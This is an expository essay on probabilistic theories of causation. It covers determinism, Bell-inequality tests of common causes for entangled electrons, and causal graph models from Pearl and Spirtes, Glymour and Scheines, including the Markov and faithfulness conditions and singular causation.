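Under determinism, the complete chance of an event, given the whole earlier state of the world, is always 0 or 1. Lewis called any intermediate chance in such a world counterfeit, because it reflects only details too small for anyone to discover beforehand. On Bohm's deterministic theory, Mellor's 10⁻¹⁰ would be the proportion of undisturbed atoms whose exact starting conditions lead to decay within the period. Bombardment would turn certain survival into certain decay for almost every atom, though a very few would have decayed anyway and a very few would survive it. Lewis acknowledged that the objection he rejected is correct under determinism, because there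 is then a fact about whether a given atom would have decayed by itself, even if nobody can discover it.

In such a world, a cause can therefore raise a complete chance only from 0 to 1, which means that the effect happened and would not have happened without the cause. This is Hume's restated definition of a cause. Intermediate probabilities are still useful to people who do not know the details, such as a doctor with a table of cancer rates, but they do not measure how strongly one particular event tended to produce another.

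Theories that use conditional probabilities also face a technical difficulty. P(E|not-C) is a fraction with P(not-C) as its denominator, so it has no value if C was bound to happen. In a deterministic world, every event that happens was bound to happen given the earlier state. Good's measure of causal tendency takes that state as given, so on a strict reading it is undefined for every actual cause in such a world. Lewis avoids the difficulty by asking what the chance of E would have been if C had not occurred. Suárez's comparison of two set-ups also avoids it, because it requires no probability for the choice between them.

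Anscombe doubted that even deterministic laws would determine everything that happens. Newton's laws fix the planets' future paths as the rules of a very simple card game fix the result once the cards are dealt. But animals run about in all directions without breaking those laws, much as chess players follow rules that don't determine their moves. This shows that laws can be exact without covering everything that happens. If every force obeys a deterministic law and nothing interferes from outside, however, the example doesn't help, because the complete state would then fix the animals' paths too. Anscombe regarded the belief that laws cover everything as a fancy encouraged by the success of Newton's astronomy.

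Lewis concluded that a theory of causation should not depend on whether the world is deterministic. Determinists and indeterminists make the same everyday causal claims, and it would be strange if one side's physics made all those claims false. A theory therefore has to work in both kinds of world, and in the same way, since "cause" does not seem to have two meanings.

Some of the theory's conclusions depend on unsettled physics, such as whether the decay of lead-210 to bismuth lowered the complete chance of the thallium that followed. Physics also determines whether anything explains why one bombarded atom decayed and another survived. On Bohm's theory the atoms differed in their exact starting conditions, but on a collapse theory they did not. On both theories, whoever switched on the box in Dretske and Snyder's example caused the cat's death, but only on Bohm's theory was switching it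 on sufficient for the death in those exact circumstances.

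## Do correlated quantum events have a common cause?

Quantum mechanics predicts correlations between chance events far apart. According to Reichenbach's principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and given that cause they should be independent.

### Two entangled electrons

Electrons have a property called spin. Measuring it along any direction gives one of two results, up or down, written +1 and −1. Physicists can entangle two electrons, so that quantum mechanics assigns a definite state to the pair but not to either electron alone. In the entangled state that most discussions use, each electron is equally likely to give +1 or −1 along any direction. But when both are measured along the same direction, the results are always opposite, no matter how far apart the electrons are.

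The quantum state of the pair does not screen off one result from the other. Given that state, each result has a probability of 1/2, so independent results would be opposite only half the time. A common cause that screened off the results from each other would have to determine both, as with Reichenbach's two geysers, which always spout together.

One possible common cause is that the electrons acquire matching instructions while they are together, as when someone posts a pair of gloves to different cities in separate boxes. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) shows that this explanation still works if each laboratory chooses at random between the same two perpendicular measurement directions.

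In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that the common-cause explanation fails for other choices of measurement direction. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) explains that his original argument relied on perfect correlations, which real experiments never achieve. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived a testable version, called the CHSH inequality after their initials.

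### Why a common cause cannot exceed 2

Suppose the left-hand laboratory measures along direction a or a′, and the right-hand laboratory along b or b′. For each pair of directions, let E be the average product of the two results. E is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they are always opposite. The CHSH sum is

S = E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′)

S would be largest if the results agreed for the first three pairs of directions and differed for the last. No set of instructions can produce this, because if the result for a matches the results for b and b′, and the result for a′ matches the result for b, then the result for a′ also matches the result for b′. All four results are then the same, and S is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

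One might hope that a common cause could do better if it gave the results certain chances instead of fixing them. To see that it cannot, let λ (lambda) stand for the common cause, described as fully as possible. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a result x on the left and y on the right is

P(x and y|a,b,λ) = P(x|a,b,λ) × P(y|x,a,b,λ)

The argument then needs three assumptions.

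Screening off means that, given λ and the two directions, the left-hand result x does not change the probability of the right-hand result, so x drops out of the last term.

**No influence between the distant measurements.** The choice of direction in one laboratory does not affect the result in the other. This removes b from the left-hand probability and a from the right-hand one, which leaves

P(x and y|a,b,λ) = P(x|a,λ) × P(y|b,λ)

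Now let A and A′ be the average left-hand results for directions a and a′, given λ, and let B and B′ be the corresponding averages on the right. All four lie between −1 and 1. Because the probabilities multiply, so do the averages, and for a given λ the CHSH sum is

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

Since A and A′ are each at most 1 in size, the sum is at most the size of B + B′ plus the size of B − B′. Those two sizes always add up to twice the larger of B and B′, ignoring signs. For example, if B is 0.6 and B′ is 0.2, the sizes add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Since B and B′ are also at most 1 in size, the sum can never exceed 2.

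Physicists measure each pair of electrons along only one pair of directions, so the four correlations come from different electrons. If the choice of directions is independent of the common cause λ, all four correlations are averages over the same mixture of common causes. Since the sum is at most 2 for every λ, it is also at most 2 on average.

Quantum mechanics breaks this limit. For the entangled state described above, E is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The best choice of directions gives these values:

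| Left | Right | Angle between them | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, at 0° | b, at 225° | 135° | 0.707 |
| a, at 0° | b′, at 135° | 135° | 0.707 |
| a′, at 90° | b, at 225° | 135° | 0.707 |
| a′, at 90° | b′, at 135° | 45° | −0.707 |

S is therefore 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, about 2.83. The results agree or differ as required about 85 per cent of the time, compared with at most 75 per cent for a common cause that meets the three assumptions. Quantum mechanics does not allow S to exceed 2√2, although *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) notes that S could in principle reach 4 without allowing either laboratory to send a message to the other.

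### Why insufficient causes do no better

The limit is the same whether the common cause guarantees the results or only determines their probabilities. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (1981), Suppes and his Stanford colleague Mario Zanotti proved a theorem that explains why. For any finite set of two-valued quantities, a factor that screens them all off from one another exists exactly when the quantities have a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values.

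If there is a screening-off factor, multiplying the separate probabilities for each value of the factor and averaging the products over those values gives a joint distribution. Conversely, if there is a joint distribution, the combination that occurs can serve as the factor. Given that three quantities have the values +1, +1 and −1, for instance, each has its value with probability 1, so they are trivially independent.

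A factor of this kind is always deterministic. So if any common cause, even a probabilistic one, screens off a set of results, some deterministic factor does too. Replacing sufficient causes with probabilistic ones therefore does not help with Bell's problem. Suppes and Zanotti warned that their factor is artificial, which limits its scientific interest. The factor resembles the list of names that made inoculation look like a spurious cause of escaping cholera.

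Joint distributions do not always exist. If one quantity is always opposite to each of two others, those two must always agree, so no joint distribution allows them to be negatively correlated. In Bell's case, the four quantities are the results for a, a′, b and b′. Nobody can measure an electron along both a and a′ at once, so experiments supply probabilities only for the four pairs. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that a joint distribution consistent with these probabilities exists exactly when they satisfy the CHSH limit, wherever one puts the minus sign in the sum. Suppes's *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (1988) reports this result and contrasts it with psychological testing. Answers to a test normally have a joint distribution, so psychologists can always find some underlying "ability" that makes the answers independent, and finding one is no evidence that people have that ability.

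### Testing the limit

Clauser and Stuart Freedman observed the first violation of a Bell inequality in 1972. Until 2015, however, every experiment left a loophole, a class of local common causes that the results did not exclude. If the laboratories are close together, a signal could carry the choice of measurement direction from one to the other. If detectors miss many particles, the ones they detect may be unrepresentative.

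*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that closed both loopholes at once. It used single electrons in two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons travelled by optical fibre to a third laboratory between them. When the photons arrived there in a particular pattern, the electrons became entangled with each other, although they had never interacted directly. About six in every billion attempts succeeded, or a few an hour.

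A random number generator beside each diamond chose the direction of measurement. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the laboratories, and each laboratory finished its measurement before any signal about the other's choice could reach it. The third laboratory's signal identified the valid trials independently of the chosen directions, and every valid trial gave a result, so the experimenters did not have to leave undetected particles out of the analysis.

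In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the three assumptions held, the probability of a violation at least this large would be at most 0.039, even if the devices could remember earlier trials. That is modest evidence, and *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) points out that with few trials, a model with a local common cause can appear to break the limit by chance.

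Later tests have made chance an untenable explanation. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run of the Delft experiment and notes that two groups had found violations with photons less than three months after the first. *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* describes over a million trials with circuits 30 metres apart. S was only 2.0747, but the probability of such a result under the three assumptions was below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

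The strongest statistical evidence comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Loophole-free test of local realism via Hardy's violation*. They tested an argument by the physicist Lucien Hardy that does not use the CHSH sum. Suppose each laboratory can use setting 1 or setting 2, each result is 0 or 1, and three combinations never occur:

- both results are 0 when both laboratories use setting 2,
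- left gives 0 on setting 1 while right gives 1 on setting 2,
- left gives 1 on setting 2 while right gives 0 on setting 1.

Instructions can then never produce two 0s when both laboratories use setting 1. If they did, the other two exclusions would require both results on setting 2 to be 0, which never happens. Yet quantum mechanics allows two 0s on setting 1 up to 9 per cent of the time.

In practice the forbidden combinations occasionally occur, and some photons escape detection. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtracted the frequencies of these events. If there were a local common cause, the remainder could not be above zero. They found a remainder of about 4.6 in 10,000 over 4.32 billion trials, and put the probability that such a cause could explain the data at no more than 10⁻¹⁶³⁴⁸.

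A larger violation of a Bell inequality is not necessarily stronger evidence. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports S = 2.583, but that analysis discards trials in which detectors did not register a photon, so the result depends on the remaining trials being a fair sample.

The independence of the settings is harder to test. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) describes attempts to choose the settings by means that could hardly be connected with the particles. A 2017 experiment used light from distant stars, and in 2018 over 100,000 people supplied random choices to 12 laboratories on five continents. No experiment can exclude a common cause that also controlled the stars and the volunteers, which *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) describes as a loophole that always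 remains.

### Which assumption fails?

Experiments exceed the limit, so at least one of the assumptions used to derive it must be false. Physicists often say that either locality or "realism" must be given up, but Wood and Spekkens complain that it has never been clear what "realism" means here. They prefer to ask what a causal explanation of the correlations would require.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1982 that correlated quantum events need not have a common cause. He rejected the common cause principle itself, so two events can be correlated even though neither causes the other and nothing screens them off. Quantum mechanics still predicts exactly how strong the correlations are. But the exception is hard to limit. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016) point out in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* that scientists rely on the principle whenever they treat two experiments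 as independent or count one team's result as confirming another's. Van Fraassen's supporters can reply that these practices need only a weaker rule, under which experiments that share no entangled particles would still be independent.

Salmon's interactive forks can describe the correlation between entangled electrons because they keep the common cause and give up screening off, but they don't explain how the correlation persists after the electrons separate. In his pool-ball example, the balls' motions just after the collision screen off one ball's fall from the other's. Bell's theorem implies that nothing entangled electrons carry away can screen off their measurement results in this way if the other two assumptions hold.

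In a footnote to his 1980 article, Salmon called the indeterminism of quantum mechanics the most compelling reason to want probabilistic causation. He treated distant correlations as a separate problem, and made "no pretence of having an adequate analysis" of them.

A subtler reply is that the four correlations need not share one common cause. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó noticed that the derivation uses the same λ for all four, whereas Reichenbach's principle requires only that each correlation have some common cause. One factor might screen off the results for a and b, and a different factor the results for a and b′. Combining these factors into one finer description might not produce a common cause of both correlations, because a finer description can restore a correlation that a coarser one removes.

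Szabó constructed a model of this kind in which the separate causes were independent of the settings and nothing influenced the distant results. But he found that combinations of those causes were correlated with the settings, so the third assumption failed. Gerd Graßhoff, Samuel Portmann and Adrian Wüthrich later derived a Bell-type inequality that allows separate common causes. The distinction exposes an unstated assumption in Bell's argument, but it has not provided a convincing way around his result.

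Bohm's theory preserves screening off but gives up the assumption of no influence. The electrons' exact positions and the wave that guides them determine both results, but the choice of direction in one laboratory can instantly affect the result in the other. In relativity, the order of two events that light cannot connect depends on the observer. Versions of Bohm's theory that respect the limit on the speed of signals therefore add a preferred time order that no experiment can detect.

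Two other proposals deny that the choice of measurement directions is independent of the electrons' earlier state. Superdeterminism holds that whatever fixes the electrons' results also influences the choice of directions. Theories of backward causation hold that the choice influences the electrons' earlier state.

### The price of a hidden influence

Wood and Spekkens argue that these causal explanations are all flawed because they require something to hide any influence between the laboratories. The results in one laboratory have the same frequencies whichever direction experimenters choose to measure along in the other, so nobody can use entangled electrons to send a message.

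In one of their examples, each pair of electrons carries a hidden fair coin. On one left-hand setting, the right-hand electron gives +1 if the coin shows heads, and on the other it gives +1 if the coin shows tails. The left-hand setting then influences every result on the right, but +1 still occurs half the time on either setting. If the coin were even slightly biased, the frequencies would change with the setting, and someone on the left could send messages faster than light.

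Wood and Spekkens call such an exact balance fine-tuning. The same kind of balance could make smoking and cancer uncorrelated even though smoking raises the risk in every group. They prove that any ordinary causal model that breaks the CHSH limit without allowing messages between the two sides must be fine-tuned, whether it uses faster-than-light influences, superdeterminism or backward causation without causal loops. The result holds whether the probabilities are frequencies, propensities or degrees of belief.

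The argument is strong but not conclusive, because avoiding fine-tuning is a rule for choosing between explanations. An exact balance would be very unlikely if the strengths of causes were arbitrary, as they are for smoking and city air, but a physical law or process might produce one reliably. In Bohm's theory, faster-than-light messages are impossible only because the particles' positions have the distribution given by the wave. Antony Valentini proposed that particles settled into this distribution over time, much as a gas settles to an even temperature. Wood and Spekkens accept that this makes the fine-tuning less objectionable. Valentini's proposal also implies that faster-than-light messages would be possible wherever particles had not yet settled.

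### A quantum common cause

Allen and colleagues keep Reichenbach's claim that correlated things have a causal explanation, but replace his claim that the effects are independent given their complete common cause. They can then attribute quantum correlations to a common cause, in this revised sense, without fine-tuning.

They begin with a justification of the claim they replace. In a deterministic world, a common cause fixes each of its effects together with other factors that bear only on that effect. If those other factors are unrelated to one another, the two effects must be independent given the common cause. Allen and colleagues repeat this reasoning for quantum systems, with the deterministic equation for the quantum state in place of ordinary determinism. If a system A is the complete common cause of systems B and C, they prove that

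ρ(BC|A) = ρ(B|A) × ρ(C|A)

This has the same form as the equation for a conjunctive fork, but ρ (rho) is a mathematical operator that represents how one system's state gives rise to another's, not a probability. For ordinary events, which have definite values, the equation reduces to Reichenbach's.

The new condition can have surprising results. Suppose a device takes a quantum system that can be in state 0 or 1, together with a blank system, and produces two systems in matching states. If the device measures the original and then prepares two copies of the result, the original is the complete common cause of both outputs. If it copies the state without measuring it, the original is not the complete common cause, because the blank system also influences both outputs. In an ordinary photocopier, by contrast, the blank paper does not alter the original document.

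This proposal gives up the assumption that a common cause is an event, or a quantity with a definite value, that one can condition on in the ordinary way. The entangled pair can then be the common cause of the two results even though their joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. The change is principled, because the new equation follows from the same reasoning as the old one. But it does not supply what Reichenbach wanted, a fact given which we learn nothing more about one result from the other.

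### Does one result cause the other?

When the measurement directions are 135° apart, a result of +1 on the left raises the probability of +1 on the right from 0.50 to about 0.85. On the simplest probabilistic theory, the left-hand result therefore causes the right-hand one. The same is true on Suppes's theory if the left-hand measurement comes first and no earlier event screens off its result from the right-hand one. If quantum mechanics is complete, there is no such event. But when the measurements are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, some observers will find that the right-hand one came first. Each result would then be a genuine cause of the other, but for different observers.

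Cartwright's test of effective strategies, by contrast, suggests that neither result causes the other. A physicist on the left can choose the direction of measurement but cannot make the result +1, and her choice does not change the probabilities of the results on the right. Salmon's and Dowe's theories also imply that neither result causes the other, unless an undiscovered process connects the two laboratories. These theories are consistent with what physicists can do with entangled particles, but they leave the correlation unexplained.

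All of this is compatible with the idea that a cause can raise the probability of its effect without being sufficient for it. Preparing the electrons in the entangled state seems a clear example of such a cause, since it raises the probability that their results will agree at 135° from 0.50, the figure for unrelated electrons, to 0.85. The problem is with screening off, the test that Reichenbach and Suppes used to discard non-causal correlations.

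The results have sufficient causes in Bohm's theory but not in collapse theories. Both kinds of theory predict correlations that exceed the CHSH limit by the amount that experiments confirm, so the experiments also do not show that the results lack sufficient causes.

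## What do causal models keep of the probabilistic theories?

Screening off fails for entangled particles, but epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists still rely on it when they infer causes from statistics. Their version is more exact than Reichenbach's or Suppes's and connects probabilities with a diagram of causes. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl in *Causality* (2000).

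### Screening off on a graph

A causal model consists of variables, a graph and probabilities. A variable may have two values, such as "smokes" and "does not smoke", or many, like income. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, so X influences Y by a route through no other variable in the model. A cause can therefore be direct in one model and indirect in a more detailed one. Following the arrows from a variable must never lead back to it. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from X by following arrows are its descendants.

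According to the Markov condition, once we know the values of X's parents, no other variable except X's descendants makes a difference to the probability of X. For instance, if smoking is the only parent of lung cancer in the graph, it screens off stained fingers from cancer.

An equivalent form of the condition is that the probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. In the population with stained fingers, the probability that someone smokes, has stains and develops cancer is

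0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

which matches the 10 people in 1,000.

The Markov condition is more precise than Reichenbach's principle about which causes screen off their effects from each other. It requires the two actors' illnesses to be independent given both the spoiled food and the draught, but not given either one alone. If a broken refrigerator spoiled the food, the refrigerator is also a common cause, but the condition does not imply that the refrigerator screens off the illnesses from each other.

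It also requires well-chosen variables. A household's combined spending on food and rent is correlated with its combined spending on rent and travel because both totals include the rent. Variables can also be too coarse. If the actors' risk depends on how badly the food has spoiled, conditioning on a variable that records only whether it has spoiled will leave their illnesses correlated.

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the causal Markov condition holds if each variable's value is determined by its parents and an error term for everything the model omits, and if the error terms are independent of one another. Pearl believes that large-scale systems are deterministic, so he attributes the probabilities to omitted factors. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical hypothesis that many systems satisfy, and add that researchers assume it when they interpret randomised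 trials. If researchers assign a drug by the toss of a coin, the patients' other characteristics do not influence who receives it. The researchers can then infer from a correlation between drug and recovery that the drug works, but only if causally unconnected variables are independent.

### What an intervention adds

P(E|C) is the probability of E in the cases where C occurs. Pearl writes P(E|do(C)) for the probability that E would have if someone intervened to bring about C. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into C and leaves unchanged the probability of every other variable given its parents.

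In the example of the country and the city, where people live influences both whether they smoke and whether they develop lung cancer. An intervention on smoking removes the arrow from place to smoking, so half the smokers would live in each place:

| | Observed rate of cancer | Rate after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Not smoking | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The right-hand column matches Cartwright's calculation for strategies, and the graph has the same role as her background contexts. If people moved to the country because they smoked, an intervention on smoking would have no arrow to remove, and the rates would stay as observed.

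Ordinary choices are often not interventions in this sense. In Papineau's example, wealthy parents are more likely to choose an expensive school, and wealth also improves children's exam results, so the results of children at expensive schools exaggerate the schools' effect. He adds that interventions cannot explain what causation is, because the definition of an intervention already mentions the other causes of the effect.

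### Do time and probability determine the graph?

Pearl proved in 1988 that only one graph fits the probabilities if

- the variables have a time order, and only earlier ones can cause later ones,
- every combination of values has a probability above zero,
- the model omits no common cause of its variables, and
- the probabilities satisfy the Markov and minimality conditions for the true graph.

The minimality condition is that removing any arrow would break the Markov condition. Each parent must therefore make some difference to the probability of its effect, given the effect's other parents.

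The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains why the theorem holds. A variable's parents are the earlier variables that remain after discarding those that make no difference to its probability once the rest are given. In the storm example, the barometer is discarded because air pressure screens it off, but air pressure stays because it still changes the storm's probability when we know the barometer reading.

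Pearl's procedure comes close to what Suppes wanted and avoids some of his difficulties. It identifies smoking as a cause of cancer even where smokers have less cancer overall, because it compares smokers with non-smokers separately in the country and in the city. It still does so when the effects of smoking and of where people live balance exactly and leave no overall correlation, a case in which Papineau's earlier definition failed.

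The requirement that every combination have a positive probability excludes sufficient causes. If a match, a burning fuse and an exploding firework always occur together or not at all, we can discard either the match or the fuse from the firework's possible parents, but the probabilities do not determine which.

The theorem is also not a definition of causation, because it assumes that no common cause is missing from the model. If the model omits air pressure, the procedure draws an arrow from the barometer to the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that causal modelling supplies postulates about how causes constrain probabilities, rather than an analysis of "X causes Y" in non-causal terms. Given those postulates and a time order, probabilities determine causes. This result is weaker than the one Reichenbach and Suppes hoped for, but more useful.

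### Colliders and the direction of causation

Reichenbach wanted to derive the order of time from causes, so he could not have used this theorem. Without a time order, researchers usually add the faithfulness condition, which requires that variables be independent only where the Markov condition implies it.

Even then, the conjunctive fork does not reveal direction. Suppose that barometer readings and storms are correlated but independent given the pressure. Three graphs imply this pattern:

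- barometer ← pressure → storm
- barometer → pressure → storm
- barometer ← pressure ← storm

A variable at which two arrows meet, called a collider, leaves a different pattern. Papineau's example is hypertension, with anxiety and excess weight as its causes. These invented figures describe 1,000 people:

| | People | With hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious and overweight | 40 | 30 |
| Anxious only | 160 | 80 |
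| Overweight only | 160 | 80 |
| Neither | 640 | 80 |

One person in five is anxious, whether or not they are overweight, so the two causes are independent. But among people with hypertension, 27 per cent of the overweight are anxious (30 of 110), compared with 50 per cent of the others (80 of 160). Someone with hypertension who is not overweight is more likely to have it because of anxiety.

Only one graph without hidden causes implies this pattern, and its arrows run from anxiety and weight into hypertension. If hypertension caused anxiety, then whatever made people hypertensive would make them anxious too, and weight and anxiety would be correlated. Many programs that infer causes from data therefore search for colliders. Hidden common causes weaken the conclusion. For example, the correlations would be the same if social class caused both anxiety and hypertension. But hypertension still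 could not be a cause of anxiety.

This method depends on faithfulness, which exact cancellation violates. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the causal strengths that cancel exactly have measure zero, which roughly means that strengths picked at random would almost never cancel. But the strengths in evolved and engineered systems are not picked at random. If a gene codes for a protein and suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein, the first gene's activity may be independent of whether the protein is present. Cartwright and Holly Andersen argue that such violations are widespread. Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable rule for choosing between hypotheses, but it is not part of what causation is.

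### Papineau's laws with independent noise

Papineau now explains why these methods work by the laws that lie beneath the correlations. He writes the hypertension example as three equations, where a and b are constants and each "noise" term stands for everything else that affects the quantity:

weight = noise₁

anxiety = noise₂

hypertension = a × weight + b × anxiety + noise₃

We can rearrange these equations so that hypertension comes first and the other two follow from it. But the noise terms for weight and anxiety would then both contain noise₃, so they would no longer be independent. Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent.

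The theory implies a version of the Markov condition for quantities that such laws govern, and it explains why exact cancellation is possible but rare. British bread prices and Venetian sea levels are correlated without a causal connection because the relevant laws link each year's price to the previous year's price, not to the sea level. Studying only patients with hypertension makes the noise terms for weight and anxiety dependent, so the resulting correlation does not indicate causation either.

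Independent noise does not always determine the direction of causation. When a linear law connects just two quantities and the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, the equations can be written with independent noise in either direction. Papineau replies that some contrived systems of laws cannot be extended to include further quantities.

His account also gives probability-raising a precise role. Suppose that circumstances X are sufficient for cancer together with smoking, and that circumstances Y are sufficient with or without it. Smokers then develop cancer in X or Y, and non-smokers only in Y. If smoking is independent of these circumstances, the difference between the two cancer rates is the probability of X without Y, which is how often smoking is decisive. With rates of 0.10 and 0.01, smoking is decisive for 9 smokers in 100.

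All this assumes determinism. If outcomes are undetermined, Papineau says, the difference measures how much smoking changes the chance of cancer on average, and someone deciding whether to smoke can use it in the same way. He also expects most laws to behave as if they were deterministic, since entanglement is rarely observed outside careful experiments. But he doubts that there is a fact about whether an undetermined event has a cause, and suggests choosing whichever way of talking is convenient. This view is hard to accept in the case of Mellor's bombarded atom.

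### Must a common cause screen off its effects if the outcome is open?

Pearl and Verma's proof needs determinism, and Cartwright argues that the Markov condition can fail without it. *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff 2018) discusses her example of a factory that runs a process that yields a chemical 80 per cent of the time. Whenever the process yields the chemical, it also yields a pollutant. Neither product causes the other. Given the process, the pollutant has a probability of 0.8, but given the chemical as well, its probability is nearly 1. The process is therefore a common cause that does not screen off the chemical from the pollutant, as in Salmon's interactive forks.

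Glymour replied that no such factory exists. A more informative reply is that the model omits a step. If the process sometimes triggers a reaction that makes both products, the reaction screens them off from each other. This seems right for any real factory, but Cartwright's point is that the idea of a chancy cause does not guarantee such a step. Gebharter and Retzlaff give other cases, including a particle that decays into two others moving in opposite directions. They propose to keep the Markov condition by adding non-causal dependences to the graph, such as the rule that a broken stone's pieces must add up to the whole.

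Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the causal Markov condition by arguing that it is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so nobody can give up one without the other. After Cartwright criticised the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged gaps in it, rebuilt it, and questioned whether the condition typically fails for by-products of chancy processes. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that their proof is invalid. She also argued that its premise is only that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, and is not about using causes to manipulate effects.

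Cartwright seems right that the condition is not part of the meaning of "cause", since the entangled electrons have no local common cause that screens off their results. How often the condition fails for larger things is an empirical question, and the factory is not evidence about that because it is imaginary.

### Suzy and Billy

Causal models also offer a new treatment of singular causation. Suzy and Billy want to break a bottle with rocks. Billy is the better shot but lets Suzy go first, and plans to throw only if she does not. He has a 10 per cent chance of departing from his plan. The chances that the bottle breaks are

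| | Billy throws | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the bottle breaks. Before anyone acted, the chances of breakage were

if Suzy throws: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545

if she does not: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811

Suzy's throw lowered the chance from about 81 per cent to 54.5 per cent, yet it plainly broke the bottle.

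Luke Glynn, who held fixed the pregnancy route in Hesslow's example, now publishes as Luke Fenton-Glynn. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, starts from a definition of singular causation that Pearl and Joseph Halpern wrote for deterministic models. In simplified form, his version divides the other variables into those on the route from C to E and those off it. C caused E if

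P(E|do(C, off-route variables as they were, U as they were)) > P(E|do(not-C, off-route variables as they were))

for every selection U of variables on the route, including the empty one. Cartwright's contexts leave out anything that C influences, but the off-route variables may include it.

Billy's decision is not on the causal path from Suzy's throw to the breakage. If we hold fixed that he did not throw, her throw raises the chance of breakage from 0.01 to 0.50, so it was a cause. Dowe's path-specific chances give a similar result, but they require us to imagine different laws of nature, and Fenton-Glynn's account does not.

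The condition on U matters when Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment and only Suzy's rock hits. Suzy had a 50 per cent chance of hitting and Billy had a 90 per cent chance. Billy's throw raised the chance of breakage from 50 to 95 per cent, but it did not break the bottle. The model now needs variables for whether each rock hits. Suppose that one hit breaks the bottle with probability 0.95 and two hits break it with probability 0.998. To avoid zero probabilities, suppose also that a rock nobody threw has a 0.01 chance of hitting.

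Given that Suzy threw and hit, the chance of breakage is 0.9505 if Billy does not throw. It rises to 0.993 if he throws, but is only 0.95 if he throws and misses, so his throw fails the test. Suzy's throw passes because, with Billy's miss held fixed, the chance is 0.02 if she does not throw, 0.48 if she throws, and 0.95 if she throws and hits.

These answers depend on which variables the model includes. In a model that omits the hits, Billy's throw counts as a cause, even though every probability in that model is correct. Fenton-Glynn describes a common remedy, on which C caused E if C counts as a cause of E in at least one appropriate model. This works only if some rule excludes the model without the hits.

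The definition also presupposes a causal graph. By Pearl's theorem, the graph can be derived from time order and probabilities if the model omits no common cause. Singular causation then rests on the same postulates as general causation. But the simplified definition still requires positive probabilities, so it does not apply to Dowe's lead-210 if the nucleus must become either bismuth or mercury, because the probability that it becomes neither is then zero.

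### Laws that leave the outcome open

Pearl's equations are deterministic and put chance into the error terms. Recent work lets the equations themselves leave outcomes open. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, gives the example of a silver atom that passes through a magnet and lands in one of two areas of a screen. A law can list these two outcomes without giving their probabilities, so Barbero treats probabilistic laws as a special case of indeterministic ones. Some notions that are equivalent under determinism, such as being a parent in the graph and being a direct cause, are then no longer equivalent.

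Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defines singular causation without probabilities. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so its breaking does not depend on her throw in the ordinary sense. Beckers simplifies the model by deleting the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle, which leaves the law that the bottle breaks if Suzy's rock hits and otherwise may or may not break. In the simplified model, the bottle might have survived without her throw, so her throw counts as a cause. He justifies the simplification by arguing that claims about singular causation serve to help people learn and communicate causal models whose details they may have wrong.

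On this approach, a cause need not be sufficient for its effect or raise its probability. It is enough that the effect might not have occurred without the cause. The drawback is that this condition does not depend on how likely each outcome is. A plant that survives weedkiller might have died if nobody had sprayed it. If the graph has an arrow from spraying to survival, the spraying therefore seems to count as a cause of survival.

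Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, given that both occurred. Its value can depend on whether the causal model is deterministic, even when the population figures are the same. Suppose the rate of lung cancer is 0.10 among smokers and 0.01 among non-smokers. If hidden factors determine who falls ill and smoking never prevents cancer, then 20 of every 200 smokers get cancer and 2 of those 20 would have got it anyway, so the probability of necessity is 18/20, or 0.90. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) instead treats the outcomes with and without the cause as independent once all relevant factors are given. If smoking is the only such factor, a smoker with cancer would still have had a 0.01 chance of cancer without smoking, so the probability of necessity is 0.99.

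### Recent uses

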